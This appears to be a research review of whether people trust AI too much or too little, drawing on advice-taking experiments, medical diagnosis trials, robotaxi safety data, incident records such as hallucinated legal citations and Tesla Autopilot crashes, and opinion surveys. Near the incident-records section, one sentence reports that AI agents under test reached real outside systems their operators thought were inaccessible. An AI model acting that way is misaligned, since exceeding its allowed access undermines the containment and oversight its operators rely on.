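Someone who first guesses 140 pounds, is advised 160 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 50%. In one experiment, all participants received the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

| Task | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "people" |
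|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting a song's place in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting whether one person would be attracted to another | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone the model's past performance, and 88% of participants chose the model's estimate over another participant's, while 66% chose it over their own. In the original experiments, people who had not seen the model's predictions either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgement.

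Even people who favor an algorithm's advice over a person's can give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their own estimates about halfway towards one stranger's guess and almost all the way towards an average of 314. They moved 24% of the way towards the stranger's guess and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, so they underused the algorithm's advice by much more than the stranger's.

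Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave advice little weight, and less than the public did, whether it came from an algorithm or other people. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. That comparison rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong for one of them, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy experts generally lose by ignoring algorithms.

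### Tasks that people want a human to do

Whether people prefer AI or humans also depends on the task. Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). They found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they favoured humans by an average of 0.50. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, for which patients often prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system because they want someone to consider their particular circumstances.

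Aversion may be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which combines two decades of experiments on consumers, found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations, but almost none in the most recent years. Aversion was also weaker in more realistic studies. People reacted more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a physical form, but in the consumer studies robots were the least popular kind of AI.

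Such averages describe preferences and cannot show that anyone is making a mistake.

### Doctors who overrule better AI

Experts have information that an AI system lacks, so it could be sensible for them to overrule it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 227 professional radiologists combined their own information with an AI system's predictions. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

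In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, an AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas seeing clinical history did. Radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, which made them more accurate when the AI was very confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. The researchers attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

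A simplified example shows how these mistakes can combine. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. After reading it, the radiologist estimates the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 2, and the AI estimates them at 4 to 1. If the AI has taken account of everything the radiologist saw, the correct odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent multiplies the odds and gets 2 to 1. If the radiologist also discounts the AI's odds to 2 to 1, the result is 1 to 1, which leaves the radiologist undecided.

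In Agarwal and colleagues' model, people whose only mistake is giving an AI's predictions too little weight still benefit from seeing them, but people who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own can end up worse off. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid both mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

Physicians with access to a chatbot have also scored lower than the chatbot did alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources and 74% for those who couldn't use GPT-4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

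Much of that gap may have causes other than doctors rejecting good advice. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the physicians wrote their own and may have received worse answers. The scoring also gave no points for blank answers, which disadvantages people working under a time limit. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little.

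A trial with a stronger model gives better evidence, because every doctor with AI received a ready-made suggestion. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 physicians, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex cases. Doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. The figure was 57.5% for doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

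Doctors in the AI group first answered without it, so the researchers could see whether its advice changed their answers. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor switched to the right diagnosis in 85 of them, or 48%, a share that Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance. Bad prompting cannot explain the other 93 cases, since the right diagnosis was on the screen.

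Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. The 69 seem to include every initially right answer, even those GPT-5 agreed with, so the figure may overstate how well people resist bad advice. The trial therefore shows under-reliance more clearly than good judgement about when to overrule the AI. It also used written cases with a single right diagnosis, and real patients' records are messier.

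Other trials suggest that training and design can reduce the problem. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a GPT-4 system customised to work through cases with doctors. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors scored 85% and 82% with two versions of this approach, compared with 75% with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. They also cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians had taken a course on using AI. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%.

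The form of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A bare diagnosis or a list of five possible diagnoses gave smaller gains that could be due to chance. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it in at least 63% of cases, compared with about 30% for wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. However, GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step than when it gave a bare diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

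Written cases may also exaggerate how much patients lose when clinicians disregard AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, and the difference was not significant after statistical adjustment. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, even perfect use of the advice could have improved results only slightly.

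### Teams of humans and AI compared with the better of the two

The pattern in these medical trials is common elsewhere. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined 370 results from experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Most of the AI systems were older types that did not generate text or images.

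In *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse the studies, which gave 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed this comparison. More capable AI had not closed this gap in the experiments published so far, although many of them tested models that are now old.

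The gap between the combined score and the better solo score reflects both over-reliance and under-reliance. If people who see an AI's answers before making the final decisions do worse than the AI alone, they must have changed more of its right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. If they do worse than they would have done without it, the AI must have led them into more mistakes than it helped them avoid. An average across both kinds of experiment cannot show whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common. The comparison also makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is, because the better of the two solo scores is more likely to have benefited from luck in that experiment.

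Results varied widely. People gained most from AI when it was better than they were. Teams in which humans and AI handled different parts of a task were more likely than other teams to beat both humans and AI working alone, or to come close. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns may not be causal, since the experiments differed in many ways. But dividing the work would avoid one problem Agarwal and colleagues found, because nobody would have to combine two opinions about the same X-ray.

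### Driverless cars

Robotaxis are the best-known case of the public fearing a system with a good safety record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared crashes of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and on similar roads. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo.

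In a survey that the American Automobile Association published in February 2025, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it. About six in ten said they were afraid to.

The crash study covers one company in a few cities, while the survey asked about self-driving vehicles in general. Someone who trusts Waymo but not its competitors could reasonably say they were afraid. Both sets of figures are almost two years old, and neither describes today's cars or opinions.

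The study covers too little driving to compare death rates on their own. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over the distance in the study. The human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a careful driver cannot assume that a robotaxi would cut their own risk by 85%. The researchers worked for Waymo, although they used crash reports that companies must file with the US government.

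The safety record is still impressive. For an ordinary passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi with an unknown driver in one of those cities, the evidence favoured Waymo. Someone who knew and accepted this evidence but still thought the robotaxi was more likely to injure them would be trusting it too little. The survey does not show how many people did so.

### When caution is reasonable

People who lack evidence about an AI system may be right to hesitate. In a series of experiments, Longoni and colleagues (2019) found that people preferred human medical providers to AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data and found that this held only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. When people knew that the AI had done better, they clearly preferred it. Patients who refuse an accurate system may therefore not know that it is accurate. Their distrust is not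 well-grounded, because the system is accurate, but it may still be justified by what they know.

Wanting a human who considers individual circumstances can also be reasonable. In Agarwal's study, radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. A patient with an unusual medical history has good reason to doubt that a system's average accuracy applies to them. That reason is weaker if the AI has the same records as the doctor and has done well with similar patients.

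Some reasons for refusing AI have little to do with accuracy. A patient may want a doctor who has to answer for a mistake, and a rejected loan applicant may want someone to hear an appeal. A robotaxi passenger may want a larger margin of safety than in their own car, because they cannot take over in an emergency. Researchers can separate such reasons from under-trust by asking people how often they think the system makes mistakes, and whether they would use it if it offered the same accountability as the human alternative.

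Experiments often remove these complications. Dietvorst's participants needed no appeal against a wrong forecast, and Bentegeac's doctors could not be sued over a written case. Both groups would have done better by deferring more. But the doctors may not have known how accurate GPT-5 was on such cases, so it is harder to call them unreasonable. In a real clinic, a doctor responsible for the outcome would also have more reason to insist on understanding a diagnosis before accepting it.

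Caution need not lead people to reject good advice. Peters and Visser argue that users need both trust and a healthy distrust, by which they mean looking for reasons why a particular output might be wrong. Someone who simply trusts a system less will reject more of its right answers along with its wrong ones. In an experiment reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human and seemed to need more evidence before accepting or rejecting the algorithm's advice, but they agreed with the algorithm as often as with the human.

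## What do incident records show about misplaced trust?

Incident records describe what happened when people relied on faulty systems outside the laboratory, where a mistake can make them lose money, their liberty or their lives. The records are useful for tracing how an error got past everyone who could have caught it, but they are a poor guide to how common such errors are because few people report a system that worked.

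### How cases enter the records

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms in which AI played a part. Anyone can submit a report, typically a news article or court document, and the site encourages people to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies. Editors then decide whether to include it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) instructs them to look for a specific event that harmed someone or nearly did, and to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editors do not investigate whether each allegation is true. They usually leave out a chatbot's wrong answer if nobody relied on it.

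The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents for that year, 56% more than for 2023. These figures are provisional because the counts for past years keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*.

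Many of the incidents have little to do with trust in AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, lists 51% of harms as intentional. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. Someone who sends money to a fraudster after watching a deepfake trusts the person it imitates rather than the AI that made it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to scan news articles from around the world and pick out those that seem to describe an AI incident or hazard. The software is much faster than human editors, but the monitor's count depends heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

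Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before. Its first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes with driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them involving Teslas. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so the figures can't be used to rank companies by safety. NHTSA narrowed the reporting rules for driver assistance in 2025, so a later fall in the count would not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

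The fourth record, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers a single kind of mistake. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists court decisions that deal with "hallucinated" material, mostly citations of cases that an AI system invented. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so the list leaves out fake citations that no judge noticed.

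Its total has risen quickly. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 2,334 by November 2026. But new cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the unfinished fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools.

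The decline may shrink as Charlotin finds more cases. The legal data company Vaquill reports that the total was 2,184 on 10 October. It then grew by 150 in about six weeks. The whole fourth quarter has only 117 cases, so at least 33 of the additions must belong to earlier quarters. The figures for recent quarters are the most likely to grow this way.

### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

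The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. According to Charlotin's summary, the claimant's lawyers had a limited research subscription and used ChatGPT to look for precedents. They then filed a document citing at least six decisions that did not exist. Checking first failed when the lawyers cited these decisions without having read them.

They had a second chance to check the citations when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them. But they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, also written by ChatGPT, instead of looking for the decisions in a law library. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, finding that they had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and misleading the court. One entry in the database covers both the first filing, which is an example of over-reliance, and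 the later conduct, which was dishonest.

Such filings continued despite the publicity. Vaquill counted 14 US entries involving lawyers for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. Some of these lawyers corrected a filing without rethinking it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, someone deleted the invented cases but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up, and the case led to the largest payment by a US lawyer in the database, about $110,000.

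Some lawyers rely on AI without having chosen to use a chatbot. According to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in 2026, apparently taking it from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. People who think they are just using a search engine may not realize there is an AI system to distrust. Social Science Space notes that hallucination cases have also involved the writing aid Grammarly.

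Others had used products made for lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which AI tools that draw on legal databases hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A lawyer could easily have assumed that software from an established legal publisher would not invent anything. In a 2026 appeal, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using one such product, and the court warned that using a trusted supplier does not remove the risk.

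Most US entries in the database concern people who represented themselves (885 of 1,492 in October 2026). In the UK, 64% of entries in the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) fall into that category, and 18% into the category for lawyers and their firms. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), blames the cost of legal help, which leaves people dependent on free or cheap AI tools. These litigants often have no training in finding judgments, and for some the alternative to a chatbot was to argue without any help. They may have been wrong to trust a particular citation but right to think they were better off with the chatbot.

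Not every problem with AI in court comes from misplaced trust. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had made up. In another, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement and told it to aim for the highest sentence and make the judge weep. The problem there was the officer's instructions, not an overestimate of Copilot's accuracy.

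### Drivers who expected the car to stop

Driver assistance can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. This separates it from the driverless robotaxis whose crash rates compare well with those of human drivers. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

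McGee stopped supervising the car when he looked down, but two earlier mistakes made that more dangerous. He used Autopilot on that road even though, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the instructions warn drivers not to use it on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic. He also wrongly believed that the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead, and told the court, "I trusted the technology too much" (Michigan Public, 2025).

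Tesla's lawyer pointed out that McGee had been through the same intersection 30 or 40 times. Such experience can mislead a driver. A trip without incident shows that the car is safe with an attentive driver, but it is little evidence of what the car will do when the driver looks away. Someone who has often supervised a system successfully may credit the system with safety that their own attention provided.

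The victims' side argued that Tesla shared the blame because it let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did not switch it off at the first signs of distraction. Tesla answered that it tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and that McGee had overridden Autopilot by keeping his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

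The verdict has stood so far. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief against the verdict, lists the appeal as pending.

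The case also shows how much the public record depends on what companies keep and disclose. According to Electrek, a Tesla engineer admitted at the trial that the company kept no records of Autopilot crashes before 2018, about three years after it launched the system. Tesla had also told the victims' lawyers that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher managed to recover it. In October 2025, the judge penalised the company, calling its violations "willful" and "deliberate". Most cases never reach trial, and a settlement usually leaves the public without a finding about what the driver believed or why the car did not stop. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports a settlement in another such case.

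Early accounts of a crash can also be wrong about Autopilot's role. A Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A record that driver assistance was on shortly before impact does not alone show that the driver was relying on it.

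### Officials who treated a computer's figures as proof

Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but it led to one of the worst known cases of officials wrongly trusting a computer. The British Post Office began installing Fujitsu's system in its branches in 1999. Faults in Horizon could make it look as if money was missing. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up any shortfall, and the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them between 1999 and 2015 for offences such as theft and false accounting.

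The Post Office could have started checking the Horizon software when subpostmasters first called its helpline. Many reported that the figures were wrong, but investigators tended to treat a shortfall as evidence against the person rather than as a reason to examine the software. The Post Office, the supposed victim, also investigated and prosecuted the cases, so it could charge people without convincing the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. The subpostmasters were right to distrust Horizon, but they could not get the data that would have proved it.

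A change in the law made it harder for defendants to challenge records from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, because it seemed burdensome and most computer errors seemed easy to spot. Courts went back to the common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless the defendant could point to evidence of a fault. In the Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence.

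The Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, over a shortfall of about £25,000 recorded by Horizon, its accounting system. Castleton represented himself and blamed Horizon, but in 2007 the judge accepted the system's figures and left him with legal costs of about £321,000. Horizon was first tested thoroughly in court after hundreds of subpostmasters sued together and could afford experts. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

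Reform of the presumption has moved more slowly. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat software-generated material, but ministers had not replaced the presumption by the end of that year. The ministry asked only about criminal cases, so a resulting reform would not have helped someone in Castleton's position.

The legal presumption that a computer was working properly makes no exception for AI, though it fits AI badly. If an accounting program reports the wrong balance, something has gone wrong, but a language model that invents a court case may be working exactly as its developers built it. A court would therefore learn little from proof that an AI system was in working order. It would need evidence of the system's reliability, meaning how often it is right on that kind of question.

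### Why rising totals may not mean more misplaced trust

An incident count can't give a failure rate, because it doesn't include how many times people used the system. Charlotin, who has collected more than 2,000 cases, told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Lee, whose list has 100 UK entries, considers them a significant problem and had expected better technology to solve it by now. Their lists can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how many court documents people have written with the help of AI.

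A count of incidents can mislead. It could rise from one year to the next even as AI becomes more accurate, if more lawyers use it, they check its work less, and courts get better at spotting fakes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents drafted with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Drafts with an invented case | 5,000 (5%) | 4,000 (1%) |
| Invented cases that lawyers catch before filing | 4,000 (80%) | 2,000 (50%) |
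| Documents filed with an invented case | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Filings that courts notice and someone records | 200 (20%) | 600 (30%) |

The recorded total triples even though the risk that a given document contains an invented case halves, from 1% to 0.5%. The lawyers have also become less careful, catching half of the invented cases instead of four fifths. If use then levelled off and AI kept improving, the recorded total could fall even if lawyers stopped checking. The decline in Charlotin's quarterly figures is therefore good news about filings, but it does not show that lawyers now trust AI more appropriately.

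Better detection could also raise a total. eDiscovery Today doubted this explanation in December 2025, arguing that better searching would also have found many cases from earlier years. This is a fair argument against detection as the only cause, but it does not rule out wider use of AI, which would raise recent figures without changing earlier ones.

Reporting is also uneven. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news, and to miss harms inside private organisations. They warn researchers not to treat its counts as safety rates. Some failures become public only because a company chooses to disclose them. In 2026, for example, developers including Anthropic (in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*) disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real outside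 systems that the operators believed were inaccessible.

The rules for inclusion create another gap. The AI Incident Database generally leaves out errors that nobody acted on, and Charlotin's list leaves out fakes that a lawyer caught before filing, so almost all the recorded cases are ones in which checking failed. Measuring how often people catch AI's mistakes requires experiments with planted errors, like those on automation bias.

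### Why under-trust leaves almost no record

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients with pneumonia and its doctors diagnose 800 of them. The doctors refuse to use X-ray software that would have raised the number to 900. Because of their refusal, 100 more patients go undiagnosed, but nobody will report these as cases of under-trust. At most, the hospital will record 200 missed diagnoses, without identifying the 100 that the software would have caught.

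The AI Incident Database's present test excludes patients who were harmed because no AI system was used, since editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened without one. News reports and lawsuits largely miss these patients too. A family can sue when a doctor follows software that wrongly gave the all-clear, but will seldom learn that a hospital had turned down better software. A regulator who worked only from incident records would therefore find many reasons for people to rely on AI less and hardly any for them to rely on it more.

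Recording how people respond to an AI system's advice can reveal under-trust, as in Bentegeac's trial. A hospital could do something similar by recording every flag its doctors overrule and later checking what was wrong with the patient. These records would still not cover doctors who never open the software.

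## What do opinion surveys show, and do they track reliability?

Opinion surveys cover people who avoid AI as well as people who use it, so they might reveal the under-trust that incident records miss. But most measure how people feel about AI rather than how often they think it is right, and someone who fears that AI will take their job may still have an accurate idea of how good it is.

### What the surveys ask

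The largest recent survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers 47 countries. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it with funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises clients on AI. They asked each person about one of four subjects, chosen at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general.

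Several newer surveys cover only the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, ran in February 2026. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) is based on another that Pew ran in June. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys, including Pew's from June and one by the polling company Ipsos.

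| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 people in 47 countries, November 2024 to January 2025 | "How willing are you to trust AI [specific application]?" | 46% willing, 19% neutral, 35% unwilling |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | About 60% not confident |
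| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" excited or concerned | 52% more concerned, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | How fast AI is developing in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Ipsos, in Roser | 2,545 US adults, October 2026 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

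The wording of a question affects the results. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it and 9% said they were mainly excited about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected the opposite. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys that Roser compared. He included only surveys that selected people at random, because polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. One such opt-in poll suggested that a fifth of Americans under 30 believed the Holocaust was a myth. Pew then put the same question to a random sample, and the figure was 3%.

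None of the US results in the table is about accuracy, but Gillespie and colleagues asked about it and got more favourable answers. About 65% of people agreed that AI systems could give accurate output and a helpful service, while 52% agreed that the systems were safe and ethically sound. They also found that 72% accept the use of AI, but this includes 39% who accept it only moderately.

Survey questions about institutions can measure something other than AI's reliability. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, when a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, this share rose by 20 percentage points among Democrats, to 74%, and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Supporters of both parties had access to the same AI systems, so changes in those systems cannot explain why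 their answers moved in opposite directions.

### Using AI without trusting it

In the Melbourne survey, 66% of people said they used AI regularly, and 54% were either unwilling to trust it or neutral. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of people must belong to both groups. If neutral answers are excluded, that minimum falls to 1%, because only 35% were unwilling to trust AI, although the true overlap may be much higher.

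Pew's results for February show a similar overlap. Six in ten US adults said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and about six in ten were not confident that US companies would handle AI responsibly, so at least roughly a fifth must fall into both groups. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to use chatbots, but also more likely to expect AI to harm them and society.

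People can use AI and distrust it without contradicting themselves. An office worker might use a chatbot every day to draft emails, where a mistake does little harm, and still not want AI to choose between job applicants. In the Melbourne survey, the researchers assigned some daily chatbot users to answer the trust question about AI in human resources. Others may use AI under pressure, since half of the employees worried about being left behind if they did not use it.

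The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% of employees rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. That figure does not show how often they skipped the check, or how many of the unchecked outputs were important enough to need one. Still, the habit causes problems that people notice, since 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

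People can check an AI answer by clicking its links. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), half of those who had seen AI answers in search results trusted them. A third said they always or often clicked the links, 37% sometimes did, and 28% rarely or never did. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a lower figure for ChatGPT, with one in four users saying they click through.

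People who get news from chatbots may be more careful. In 27 countries and territories surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents always or often clicked through to the original source. That is a little under half of the chatbot news users, though rounding makes the fraction uncertain. They were more likely than users of search engines or social media to click in order to verify the news. But people may misremember or exaggerate how often they click, and many who click want more detail. Someone who never clicks may also check the story elsewhere.

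One person can therefore use AI daily, accept its answers unchecked and tell a pollster that they distrust it, though these totals do not show how many people do all three. Even so, rising use is poor evidence of rising trust, and people who say they distrust AI may still need protection from over-reliance.

### AI answers about the news

News is one of the few subjects on which researchers have measured both public trust in AI and the quality of its answers. The most extensive test of the answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

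The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not all of these were factually wrong. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and an entirely true answer could fail on sourcing because it cited nothing. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20%, and 14% lacked important context.

The raters had a stake in the results because they work for broadcasters, which may lose audiences to AI assistants. The test also differed from ordinary use because each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Even so, an accuracy problem in one answer out of five is serious for anyone who accepts every answer.

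Surveys of the British public differ on how much people trust AI summaries. Ipsos' *Trusted News*, a study for the BBC, found that just over a third of UK adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. (The foreword to the EBU and BBC study uses the phrase "completely trust", a much stronger claim.) YouGov's *Do the British public trust search engine AI summaries?* reports a February 2025 poll of 2,001 adults, in which 42% found AI search summaries trustworthy and 35% did not.

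*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a survey of 2,002 adults in December 2025, reports the highest figures. Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots' accuracy "at least somewhat" on elections, health, climate change, public services and the law. "At least somewhat" is a low bar. The participants came from a website that pays people to take part in research, and although the sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region, 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. These people also trusted chatbots more than they trusted traditional news sources.

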